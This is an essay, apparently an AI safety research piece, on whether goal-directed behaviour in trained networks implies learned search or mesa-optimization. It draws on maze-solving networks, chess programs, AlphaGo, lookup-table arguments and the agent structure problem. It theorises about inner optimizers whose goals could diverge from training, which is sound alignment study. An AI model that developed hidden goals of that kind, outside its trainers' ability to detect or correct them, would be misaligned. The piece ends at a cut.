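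To test whether a network's activations contain some fact, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the fact from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The maze network's input image already contains the position of the cheese, so a good enough probe could find the cheese in the raw pixels, before the network has computed anything. A powerful probe might even calculate the shortest route from the positions of the walls and the cheese, and its success would look like evidence that the network had planned the route. Even if the network did compute the position of the cheese, its later layers might ignore the result.

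Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes a similar situation in an ordinary computer. To run a chess program, an interpreter may read the program's file from the disk. The chess program never reads that file, so Cummins says the file represents the rules to the interpreter and not to the chess program. Dennett's definition also requires a reading mechanism inside the system, but a probe is one that the researcher has added.

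To show that a network uses a state, researchers have to intervene on that state and produce a specific effect. If they scramble some activations and the mouse wanders aimlessly, this shows only that those activations mattered for something. Editing the apparent position of the cheese and seeing the mouse go to the new position is much better evidence. But the mouse could do this without comparing outcomes, by following local rules such as moving up whenever the signal for cheese is above it and no wall is in the way. To show that a network compares outcomes, researchers have to find the candidates and the predictions, which is partly why the Sokoban-playing network is interesting.

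The requirement that a goal be replaceable is close to a definition by the safety researcher Mark Xu in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*. Roughly, an agent is *mechanistically* goal-directed if one can separate it into a fairly compact goal and an optimization process that can pursue it in a broad range of environments. A network could fail this test and still represent a goal. For example, training might produce a search so specialized for finding cheese that it would be useless for finding anything else.

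### The chess program and its queen

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like representations in the head. In reply, Dennett recalled hearing the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful to opponents, who could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet according to Dennett, nothing in the program explicitly represented this rule.

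The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains the standard reply, which distinguishes the rules a system follows from the data those rules operate on. No computer can represent all of its rules explicitly, because some have to be hard-wired, but the data must be explicit, since a rule can't operate on something that isn't there. Fodor could therefore accept that the queen's early appearance was a by-product of the program's rules, while insisting that the program explicitly represented the board and the pieces. He required a person's mind to explicitly represent any thought that is an actual step in their reasoning and helps cause the next step.

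This defends Fodor's theory of thought, but it does not help someone infer a goal representation from behavior. Both philosophers can agree that the program reliably brings its queen out without representing that aim anywhere, but they disagree about whether saying "it thinks it should" explains anything. According to Chandler, Fodor held that explanations by belief and desire work only when they pick out a real internal state that causes the behavior. On that view, an observer who successfully predicts the program's moves still has to establish that the state exists.

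Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, complained that he had yet to see an argument that gets from the practical need to talk about beliefs to the conclusion that beliefs are real inner states. But he liked Fodor's tactic of trying the boldest and simplest theory first. He wrote that biologists had learned a great deal by treating genes as discrete units in DNA, even if the molecular details fit that picture imperfectly. Researchers who examine a network can likewise look for a discrete goal state first and give up the idea if the internals don't match.

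Cummins described several ways the chess program could have acquired its habit of deploying its queen early. It might form the goal during play. If it has a rule to set itself the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, and those circumstances usually arise early, when the queen is still the highest-rated piece, it will regularly form the goal of deploying the queen. Reading the code would not reveal that goal, but it would be in the computer's memory during the game. Cummins considered this case boring because the program does represent the goal. Researchers face a similar choice of where to look in a neural network, whose weights correspond loosely to the code and whose activations correspond to the memory.

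In Cummins's more interesting cases it never does. One imaginary program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and moves on to a higher-rated piece only if it finds no acceptable move. It rates aggressive moves highly, which works well later in the game. But few opening moves are aggressive, so it rejects the moves of its lesser pieces and gets to the queen too soon. Another program uses poor tactics for controlling the center of the board, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect the program's knights. Cummins observes that early deployment of the queen is then really the opponent's goal.

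These programs would behave alike against good opponents but differently in other situations. The program with poor tactics would probably leave its queen on its starting square against a weak player who didn't exploit those tactics. The program that overrates aggression would still bring its queen out, but its designer could prevent this by changing how it rates opening moves. Neither change would have much effect on a program with a stored goal of deploying its queen.

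Cummins also imagines a program that does contain the instruction to deploy the queen early in the game. He denies that even this program believes it should do so, because it executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The program can't use the rule as a premise or check it against evidence. The difference may not matter much to an engineer, though, since someone who found the instruction could change "queen" to "knight" and get different behavior.

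Chandler prefers to say that the program tacitly desires to get its queen out early, in the way that a fungus that strangles roundworms wants to kill them. On this account, a system tacitly desires whatever its behavior has the function of bringing about, as long as no internal state has the function of triggering that behavior. The account fits the fungus better than the program, since the rival designer was describing the early queen moves as a flaw. The desire also depends on what design or evolution selected the behavior for, so the account gives no reason to expect a goal representation.

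### AlphaGo with and without its tree search

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combines trained neural networks with a search procedure that programmers wrote. A *policy network* identifies promising moves, and a *value network* estimates which player will win from a given position. The search procedure uses both to explore a tree of possible continuations and selects a move that does well in them. The complete system is an optimizer, but it isn't a mesa-optimizer because training didn't produce the search.

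The networks still play Go very well without the tree search. The policy network can play the move it rates highest. Its programmers did not give it a way to compare outcomes, and finding out whether it learned one requires examining its internals. The value network only rates positions, so separate code has to try each legal move, get the network's rating of the resulting position, and choose the best move. This is a search one move deep with winning as its objective, so the 2019 definition, taken literally, makes even this system an optimizer. How much a system searches is therefore more informative than whether it searches.

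An observer might have trouble telling from the moves alone whether the tree search was running. The difference matters most in unfamiliar positions, where the networks' estimates may be wrong and searching ahead could reveal the mistake.

AlphaGo also shows that even when a system's objective is easy to find and replace, the learned knowledge around it can be specific to the old goal. If someone reversed the sign of the value network's estimates to make AlphaGo lose, the search procedure would run as before. But the policy network would still assign high probability to strong moves, and the value network would still predict the outcome of play in which both sides try to win.

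### Regression inside a transformer

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues trained the transformers in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest sequences, one linear rule turns each item into the next, and the network has to work out the rule from the items so far. The hypothesis was that it does so by regression, which means that it fits a rule Φ to the sequence by reducing the squared error:

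L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

Here sₜ is the item at step t, and the sum runs over the pairs of neighboring items the network has received. For example, in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, each number is twice the one before. With Φ = 0, the error is ½(4 + 16 + 64), or 42. With a suitable step size, gradient descent moves Φ to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The corresponding predictions for the next number are 8, 12 and 14, which approach the correct answer of 16. The network's weights stay fixed because Φ exists only in its activations.

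Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different points in a sequence, can carry out one step of this kind. They also showed that a deeper stack of layers can approximate the best-fitting solution, with an error that shrinks as layers are added. The one-layer proof assumes that the network holds each item together with the one before it. Their trained networks received the items one at a time, so the theory predicted that early layers would learn to pair them. Probes supported this prediction by recovering item 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at step 50.

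The probe result shows only that the networks had the pairs used in the regression, which other prediction methods could also use. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore designed a new layer that solves the regression in one step. They reasoned that this layer should improve a transformer's performance if ordinary transformers were already approximating that solution. They concluded that, on these artificial tasks, training had produced a gradient-based optimizer spread over several layers.

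This counts as optimization by the 2019 definition if one reads "explicit" loosely, since Hubinger and colleagues include learning algorithms among their examples, and here a learning algorithm runs inside the network. It is less clear on a strict reading, because the layer in the one-layer construction computes the improved prediction directly and never calculates L. The objective is therefore built into the weights, just as Cummins's instruction is built into the chess program.

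In either case, the objective only concerns how well a rule fits numbers the network has already received. So finding an optimizer in a network is not enough to show that the network has goals like an agent's. One also has to find out what the optimizer's objective is about.

### Conjectures linking behavior to mechanism

Mark Xu's post uses finite automata to illustrate how behavior and mechanism can differ. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed number of states. A deterministic automaton always has exactly one possible next state, while a nondeterministic one may have several. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, but the equivalent can be much larger. For example, checking whether the tenth symbol from the end of a string is a 1 takes a nondeterministic automaton 11 states and a deterministic one 1,024.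 Xu would call the larger machine deterministic in mechanism but nondeterministic in behavior, because the nondeterministic automaton is a simpler description of what it does. Similarly, a network's behavior could be easiest to describe with a goal even if its mechanism doesn't contain one.

He then conjectured that behavior and mechanism usually do go together under certain assumptions, for example that the goals are complicated enough and the environment diverse enough:

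| If an agent's behavior shows that it... | ...then its mechanism will include |
|---|---|
| is goal-directed | a goal and a process that optimizes for it |
| tends to achieve its goal | explicit optimization |
| achieves its goal efficiently | a large amount of optimization |
| achieves its goal reliably | a robust optimization process |
| appears to have one of a narrow range of goals | an explicit representation of that goal |
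| extends its goal to new situations in a desirable way | a goal expressed in high-level concepts |
| has a large-scale goal over a long time | a simple goal |

His mechanistic definition does not require planning far ahead. He considers far-sighted agents more dangerous than near-sighted ones but no more goal-directed, since their mechanisms might differ only in the number that sets how much later rewards count.

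Adam Shimi, whose literature review Mark Xu had drawn on, broadly agreed with the conjectures for agents that are competent enough and generalize well enough. But he objected to the post's example of a maze solver that behaves the same whether it uses good heuristics or a systematic search, arguing that the two would match only in the mazes used for training and testing, not in every possible maze. If he is right, more varied tests should make behavior better evidence of an agent's internal mechanism.

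The post offers no proofs and attaches an open question to nearly every conjecture. One question is how much "cached optimization" a set of heuristics can hold. A programmer could fill in a tic-tac-toe table by running a search once for every position, and a program using the table could then play perfectly without searching. This works because tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, but Go has far too many. Another question is whether a simple goal is more likely to be explicitly represented or just easier to imitate with heuristics. A mouse that heads for the top-right corner might store the corner as its target, or it might only have learned to favor moving up and to the right.

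## Whether goal-directed behavior implies an inner optimizer

People who infer an inner optimizer from a network's behavior rarely spell out the argument. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. Assuming that the network pursues some goal G predicts its behavior better than any rival assumption.
2. A network can steer reliably toward G only if it has information about G.
3. That information must take the form of an explicit objective, which the network consults while it searches for a way to reach G.

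If all three are true, a network that reliably gets a mouse to the cheese must be an inner optimizer.

The claim that a goal predicts the network's behavior is the easiest to accept, because observers can check it and it is true of many trained networks, at least in the situations tested. Several goals may predict the behavior equally well, but the rest of the argument is the same for each.

The claim that a goal-directed system has information about its goal is true only if "has information" covers facts about the surroundings that the system merely exploits. Suppose the cheese can be on any of 24 squares and the mouse always takes a direct route to it. Its moves must then depend on where the cheese is, but the relevant information could be in the picture the network receives, in weights adjusted by training, or in the layout of the maze. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl because the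 shape of the bowl guides it there, even though the marble contains no information about where the bottom is.

The faulty step in the argument is the claim that the information must be an explicit objective that a search uses. This claim implies that only one kind of mechanism can produce reliable pursuit of G, so a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

### A table, a wall-follower and a planner

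Three very different programs could control a mouse on a five-by-five grid with cheese on one square.

The simplest program to describe is a lookup table like the one for tic-tac-toe, with a move for each situation. If the grid has no walls, the mouse can be on any of 25 squares and the cheese on any of the other 24, so the table has 600 entries. Someone could fill them in by hand so that the mouse always takes a shortest route. The program never compares one move with another, and no entry identifies the cheese as the goal.

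Walls make the table much larger. Each of the remaining 23 squares can be open or a wall, so there are 2²³, or about 8.4 million, arrangements for each of the 600 placements of mouse and cheese. The table then needs about 5 billion entries, including some for mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Two bits are enough to specify one of four moves, so the table takes up about 1.3 gigabytes and fits on a phone. A six-by-six grid needs about 22 trillion entries, and a seven-by-seven grid about 330 quadrillion.

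The cheese-seeking maze network is too small to contain such a table in full. Its 3.5 million numbers, at 32 bits each, total 112 million bits, about a ninetieth of the size of the table for the five-by-five grid. But a network can replace many entries with one rule. On the open grid, the rule "move sideways until you are in the same column as the cheese, then move up or down" replaces all 600 entries. It uses the position of the cheese but involves no search.

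A wall-follower uses even less information. It keeps its right hand on a wall by turning right whenever it can, otherwise going straight, otherwise turning left, and turning back only in a dead end. It needs to register which neighboring squares are walls and which way it is facing. If every wall connects to the outer boundary, the mouse will reach any exit in that boundary, because the walls form one continuous surface and the mouse eventually touches all of it, including the edge of the exit. In a maze with narrow corridors and no loops, the mouse also passes through every corridor, so it comes across the cheese wherever the cheese is. The program has no goal, map or search, and the layout of the maze guides the mouse, as with the marble in the bowl.

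The method can fail in mazes where some walls are disconnected from the rest and surrounded by a loop of corridor, because a mouse that starts with its hand on one of these walls will circle it forever.

A planner, by contrast, labels the mouse's square 0, the open squares next to it 1, their unlabeled open neighbors 2, and so on until it reaches the cheese. Then it traces the labels back to the mouse and outputs the first step of that route. It finds a shortest route in any maze that has one, with or without loops. A network that had learned to do this would be an inner optimizer by the 2019 definition, because it would explore possible routes and select one by whether it reaches the cheese and how short it is. Changing "cheese" to "water" in the stopping test would send the mouse to the water.

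An engineer could run the planner once for each of the 5 billion situations and store its answers in the table. The table and the planner would then make the same move in every possible five-by-five maze, so even a complete record of the mouse's moves wouldn't show which program was in control. Reliable pursuit of the cheese therefore doesn't imply that the program controlling the mouse is searching.

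### Ned Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) used a lookup table to attack the similar inference that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. He pointed out that people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. In principle, a large team could list every such conversation in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by imagining how Block's Aunt Bertha would reply.

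The machine stores this list on tape. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. The machine searches its tape the way someone looks up a word in a dictionary, without rating replies by what they would achieve.

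*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processes, disqualifies it as intelligent. That dispute is about what intelligence is. Whether the machine is an optimizer is easier to settle, because the 2019 definition is based on internal structure.

Block anticipated the objection that nobody could build his machine. He supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he was refuting a claim about what intelligence is. The same reply works against the claim that goal-directed behavior *must* come from search, but not against the weaker claim that search is the most likely explanation in a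 real network, because no real network could store the table.

Another proposal was to count a system as intelligent only if it also avoids this explosion in size. Block answered that this adds a condition on how the system works inside, so anyone who accepts it is no longer defining intelligence by behavior. Similarly, knowing that a network reliably pursues the cheese and has only 3.5 million weights is better evidence of a compact method than knowing its behavior alone, but the number of weights is a fact about the network's inside. Engineers can still use that fact, since they know how large their networks are.

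In another of Block's examples, a man named Jones holds his own against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. The grandmasters search for good moves, and Jones only relays them. When an engineer uses a planner to fill in a lookup table, the search also happens outside the table, but before the table is used. Scott Garrabrant, who coauthored the 2019 paper, has asked whether agent-like behavior always requires something agent-like, either in the system or in its history.

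### The wasp and the cricket

Cognitive scientists often illustrate mindless goal pursuit with the digger wasp *Sphex*. She paralyzes a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes inside, apparently to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. According to the usual story, this once happened forty times in a row. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behavior that only seems intelligent.

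At first, we can predict the wasp's behavior well by assuming that she inspects the burrow to make sure it is ready for the cricket. After the experimenter interferes, we can predict it better by assuming a chain of triggers, in which a cricket at the entrance sets off an inspection even if she has just made one.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origins and found the evidence much less clear. The French entomologist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also described a colony of the same species whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, tested a related wasp on several days. The wasp skipped the inspection on the fifth attempt one day, and after seven inspections on another. In 1985, Jane Brockmann published a more systematic study of 31 wasps. She moved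 each wasp's prey to as many as 15 places. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

Neither result reveals the mechanism. The wasp may finally drag the cricket straight in because repetition has weakened her tendency to inspect, not because she has compared two plans. She may also have good reason to keep inspecting. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and reentering the nest was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Keijzer also describes wasps of another genus that turn around inside the burrow before they grab their prey, so they would need a new way of turning if they skipped the visit. A planner might well repeat the visit too. Interfering with behavior therefore helps to identify a mechanism only if one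 can say what behavior each candidate mechanism would produce next.

### Why training might favor search

Goal-directed behavior doesn't prove that a network searches, but it could make search likely, given the methods and tasks engineers use to train networks. Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to expect learned search: the diversity of tasks and the pressure for compact solutions.

The diversity argument treats optimization as a quantity. Each time an optimizer halves the set of options still under consideration, it has applied one bit of optimization, so ten bits narrow 1,024 options down to one. Training can apply this effort in advance, by tuning the network's responses, or it can produce a network that applies some of it on the spot. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. Producing a network that can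 apply x bits by itself costs f(x), and training spreads the rest evenly over the N situations. Hubinger and colleagues propose that training will choose the x that makes the total for each situation as large as possible:

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

The form of f is unspecified, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose training has P = 10,000 bits of optimization available, and giving the network x bits of search ability takes f(x) = x² of them. With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5, and each situation gets 1,002.5 bits instead of the 1,000 it would get if the network did no search. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50, which raises the amount per situation from 100 bits to 125. With 200 kinds, training should use all its bits on search ability, which doubles the amount per situation from 50 bits to 100. Search helps more as the number of situations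 grows because training must divide its direct tuning among them, while the network can apply its full search ability in each one.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most questionable one here is that every situation needs its own policy. A wall-follower solves every loop-free maze with one rule, so N for that task is closer to 1 than to the vast number of such mazes. Diverse situations therefore favor search only when no simple rule covers them all.

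Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the compression argument with a long maze, where a general procedure takes up less space than a list of turns. A planner of a few dozen lines of code could replace a table of more than a gigabyte. They see chess and Go as good candidates for this compression because one strategy, a tree search guided by heuristics, works well across an enormous number of positions. By contrast, a classifier that has to learn random labels can't compress them, because they follow no pattern.

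Several features of training favor compact solutions. A network has a fixed number of weights, engineers often penalize large weights or make different parts of the network share weights, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data even without such measures. But in loop-free mazes, selecting only for compactness would produce the wall-follower rather than the planner, because the wall-follower's rule is only a few lines long.

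A short program can also take a long time to run. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage search, because it favors working out useful heuristics beforehand. They speculate that the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. A program can use one instruction a thousand times, but a circuit needs separate gates for each use, so its size reflects the amount of computation rather than the length of the equivalent program. A network whose layers all have their own weights is similar. It may have to learn the same search step several times, which would make a planner less compact in a network than in code.

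"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) discusses two other conditions that affect how likely an inner optimizer is. If the task involves predicting people, who often plan, a network may learn to model plans and then reuse that ability to make its own. If programmers supply a search procedure, as they did for AlphaGo, the network has less need to learn one. The paper also suggests that most of the optimization work in many networks of the time probably happened during training, since engineers spent far more computation on training a network than on running it. On that view, the typical result was a collection of highly tuned heuristics.

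### Compact heuristics that generalize

A network can succeed in new situations without learning to search, because a heuristic can generalize very widely, as real maze-solving networks show. Advocates of learned search often cite such success because a memorized table can't explain it.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested DT-Net, a network that other researchers had trained on 50,000 loop-free mazes, all 9 by 9 pixels. It receives a picture of a whole maze and has to output a picture of the route. DT-Net is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly, and it can run for longer on harder problems. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved every loop-free test maze, including 100 at each of ten sizes up to 99 by 99.

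DT-Net makes the characteristic mistake of a maze-solving method called dead-end filling, although an observer might easily conclude that it had learned to search for routes. When Knutson and colleagues gave it mazes with loops, its accuracy fell sharply, and running it for longer didn't help. Its wrong answers still contained the loops. Dead-end filling blocks off every dead end except the start and the target, then blocks off the new dead ends this creates, and continues until none are left. This leaves only the route in a loop-free maze, but it leaves loops in place because they have no dead ends.

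When the team compared DT-Net with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes, the outputs were identical 98.8 percent of the time, including the mistakes. Dead-end filling doesn't compare routes or measure their length. Each step only checks whether a square has more than one way out, though one could still describe this as a search by elimination. But all the training mazes had started in a dead end, and when the start had several open neighbors, DT-Net's accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes dropped from 100 percent to 72 percent, although dead-end filling would have solved those mazes.

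Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on a set of mazes, a small share of which had loops. Overall accuracy rose dramatically, which fits the diversity argument. But the new networks were worse at solving mazes larger than the training ones, and the team could not match their answers to any known algorithm. The more varied training had replaced a neat heuristic with a more accurate but messier method, with no clear sign of a planner. These results come from one task and a few small networks, so they don't refute the diversity argument. They do show that networks can do something other than memorize or plan, and that a little variety in training may not be enough to produce search.

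### Searching in advance

A table that an engineer fills in with a planner is an extreme case of *amortized optimization*, in which the optimization happens during training and the network stores the results. It is called amortized because the computation spent on optimizing is spread over many uses.

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) represents an optimization problem as a function f(y; x), where x is the situation, y is a candidate solution, and f measures how bad that candidate is. An ordinary optimizer receives x and searches for the y that makes f smallest. An amortized optimizer learns from many examples to go directly from x to a good y. A *fully amortized* optimizer no longer uses f after training. In one model of handwritten digits, solving a batch of 1,024 optimization problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while a trained network produced solutions of the same quality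 in 0.4 milliseconds.

According to Amos, reinforcement learning researchers almost always amortize in this way, since the policy they train maps a situation straight to an action. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, contrasts such policies with *direct* optimizers, which choose actions by assessing the value of specific courses of events. A model can also combine the two approaches. Models that Amos calls *semi-amortized* typically make a guess and then use the objective to improve it over several steps. A network that learned to do this by itself would fit the 2019 definition of an optimizer, though it might need only a few steps of search because its first guess was so good.

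Chess shows how far amortization might go. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a straightforward learned policy would plausibly have to do something like a tree search to play well. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish, which does search, to evaluate the moves in 10 million games. They trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these evaluations. The best program had no search procedure around the network, but it reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. It couldn't have memorized the answers, because chess has far too many positions.

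Stockfish searched extensively to produce the training data, so the network's strength may come from stored results and the patterns among them. The network may instead have learned to look ahead internally. Its rating is compatible with both explanations, because "no explicit search" describes the programmers' code, not the computation the network learned. Ruoss and colleagues also could not distill Stockfish's judgments into their networks perfectly.

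Amortization and learned search work best under nearly opposite conditions. Amos says fully amortized models do well when the solutions are predictable and the range of situations isn't too large. Outside that range, a direct optimizer can still check candidates against its objective, while a fully amortized model has to extrapolate from answers it has already learned. The more a network succeeds in situations that differ in kind from its training, the harder it is to explain its success by stored results alone.

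### What gradient descent can build

Even if a planner would be the best solution to a task, training might not find it. Each small change gradient descent makes has to improve performance, or at least not hurt it much, given what the rest of the network already does. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem *reachability*. They note that much of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all.

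To plan a mouse's route to cheese in a maze, a network has to represent squares the mouse isn't on, work out which ones connect, keep track of the routes and select one. Labeling distant squares doesn't help unless the network can also trace the labels back to the mouse. A rule like "if the cheese is directly to the right and there is no wall in between, go right" earns reward as soon as the network learns it, and so does each further rule of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues argue that gradient descent tends to develop components with few dependencies first. They were discussing which objectives an inner optimizer would acquire, but their argument is also a reason to expect simple rules to appear before search. Shard theory explains goal pursuit as the result of many learned influences of this sort.

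If the simple rules reach the cheese in nearly every training maze, a planner would improve performance very little. But if the mazes are so varied that the rules keep failing, training will still favor changes that work better. A planner could also develop gradually, since looking one step ahead may work slightly better than not looking ahead, and looking two steps ahead may work better still. The objection therefore makes search less likely early in training and on easy tasks, but doesn't rule it out.

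Another obstacle is serial depth, the number of computing steps a network can carry out one after another before it acts. If each layer extends a route by one square, a network with 15 layers can trace routes of at most 15 squares. *Can You Learn an Algorithm* (2021) reports that extra steps helped recurrent networks trained on small mazes solve larger ones. With the 20 repetitions used in training, equivalent to 84 layers, the networks solved about half of the larger mazes. With five more repetitions, some solved over 70 percent. The recurrent networks also did better on the larger mazes than ordinary networks of the same effective depth.

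But a network with limited depth could still search for a route. It could join short stretches of route into longer ones, and since each round can double the length, six rounds are enough for a route of 64 squares. It would, however, have to keep track of many pairs of squares at once. A mouse also needs only its next move, so the network could look a few squares ahead and use a learned estimate for the rest of the way. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to be more likely in networks that can store intermediate results and return to them, as recurrent networks can. Limited depth also restricts some heuristics, including dead-end filling, which needs many rounds in a large maze.

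### How mazes with loops change the odds

Bayes' rule can combine all these considerations. The odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the observation is under the first hypothesis than under the second. Arguments about diversity, compactness and gradient descent help to set the starting odds, and the network's behavior then shifts them.

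Suppose a network reliably gets a mouse to the cheese in its training mazes, none of which have loops. An observer considers three mechanisms the network might contain: a table that mainly covers the training mazes, a wall-follower, and a planner. The observer thinks the wall-follower is most likely because it is so compact. The mouse then reaches the cheese in five new mazes without loops, and then in five with loops.

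| | Table | Wall-follower | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of success in a new loop-free maze | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of success in a maze with loops | 20% | 30% | 90% |
| Probability after five loop-free successes | 0.02% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Probability after five more successes, with loops | under 0.001% | 2.4% | 97.6% |

Success in the loop-free mazes makes the table very unlikely. But the odds between the wall-follower and the planner stay at six to one, however many loop-free mazes are added, because both are equally likely to succeed in them. Each success in a maze with loops is three times as likely for the planner, so five successes multiply the odds in its favor by 3⁵, or 243. As with the devaluation tests on rats, one well-chosen change in the situation can provide more evidence than any number of trials in familiar situations.

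The final figure of 97.6 percent depends heavily on which interiors the observer considered. A mouse could also mark each passage it takes and turn back when it reaches a junction that already has a mark. With suitable instructions for choosing the next passage, this rule leads the mouse to the cheese even if the maze has loops. Computer scientists call the method depth-first search, but the mouse searches by walking and doesn't predict where any passage leads. Suppose the observer gives this rule a starting probability of 10 percent, taken from the wall-follower's 60, and the same 90 percent chance of success as the planner in both kinds of maze. After the same ten successes, the planner and the marking rule each have a probability of 49.5 percent.

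Another test, whether the mouse takes a shortest route, can distinguish the planner from the marking rule, because the marking rule often leads the mouse into dead ends. If the planner takes a shortest route in 90 percent of mazes and the marking rule does in 20 percent, five shortest routes in a row multiply the odds in favor of the planner by about 1,800. But an amortized network that had learned from a planner's routes would take short routes too. In mazes similar to its training mazes, it might take a shortest route almost as often as the planner, so the same result would barely change the odds between the planner and the amortized network.

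## What has been proved about the insides of capable agents

Arguments about diversity, compactness and gradient descent bear on how likely a trained network is to use search, but they are not proofs. A proof would show that any system with a certain kind of behavior must have a certain kind of internal structure. The theorems so far concern what a capable agent must know about its surroundings, and none shows that the agent searches or stores a goal.

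### The agent structure problem

In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. One definition Garrabrant considered for such an architecture was a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. Lookup tables seem to be counterexamples, so Garrabrant broadened the idea. Under the broader version, if a program behaves like an agent, there must be something agent-like in the program, in the causal history that produced it, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. If an engineer used a planner to fill in a table, the planner counts as the agent-like part. The third possibility covers cases like a program that prints every possible table. One of those tables plays brilliant chess, but picking it out would take something that can recognize brilliant chess.

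This makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful for judging a trained network. Every trained network has an optimizer in its history, namely the training process, so the conjecture could hold for all of them even if none had learned to search. Garrabrant was also inclined to count evolution as agent-like, in which case the digger wasp fits the conjecture regardless of what happens inside her. Garrabrant admitted that the terms were fuzzy, and mostly doubted that anyone could define them so that the claim was both true and useful.

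Later versions require the architecture to be inside the system. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, starts with a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. He wants to prove that the system contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system gets larger or optimizes harder. Thomas Kwa had offered a prize for a precise statement and proof of this claim, starting at $5,000 and shrinking to zero over about a year. Wentworth wanted to prevent people from solving the wrong problem, so he rules out proofs that a system merely behaves *as if* it had a world model, and proofs that only work in worlds where nothing is hidden from the system.

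Wentworth defines a search process as a subsystem that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan, while exchanging almost no other information with the rest of the system. This is stricter than the 2019 definition of an optimizer because it requires a separate part, but looser because that part doesn't have to compare candidates. An amortized module that turned goals directly into plans would seem to qualify.

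A commenter on the post doubted that capable agents need separate parts for modeling and planning, and sketched an agent without them. This agent starts with a plan and samples several possible models of the world. It adjusts the plan slightly to suit each model, giving more weight to models that better fit its observations, and repeats this many times. It should end up with the same plan as an agent that first models the world and then plans, but it never stores an overall picture of the world. The commenter conceded that this method generally takes more computation. The most efficient agents may therefore still keep modeling and planning separate.

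*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) describes an agent as having three parts: a world model, a planning module, and a representation of its values. Altair imagines running every possible policy in a wide range of environments and discarding those that perform poorly. The remaining policies would still include good lookup tables, so Altair also discards policies whose descriptions are too long. The length limit must allow at least one real agent, since otherwise there might be no good policies left. Altair hopes for a theorem that gives the minimum amount of agent structure a network must have, based on its size, how long it ran and how well it performed.

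Altair did not define "amount of agent structure" and wrote that the idea was not yet even a conjecture, because a conjecture needs a mathematical statement that is either true or false. Altair also told a reader that the method wouldn't detect an inner agent that had not affected performance during the period measured. Even a finished theorem of this kind would have this limitation, which matters for AI safety.

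Nobody has proved any of these versions. *Agent structure problem*, a page by the research group Dovetail, describes the whole idea as a "pre-formal conjecture". Researchers have made some progress on ruling out lookup tables. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, points out that even under the most efficient encoding, a table keeps growing with the number of entries, so a program that computes the answers is eventually shorter. In any finite environment, some finite table comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance, so *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* looks at how performance changes as the environment gets bigger. Ruling out tables still leaves policies that don't plan, such as wall-following.

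### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

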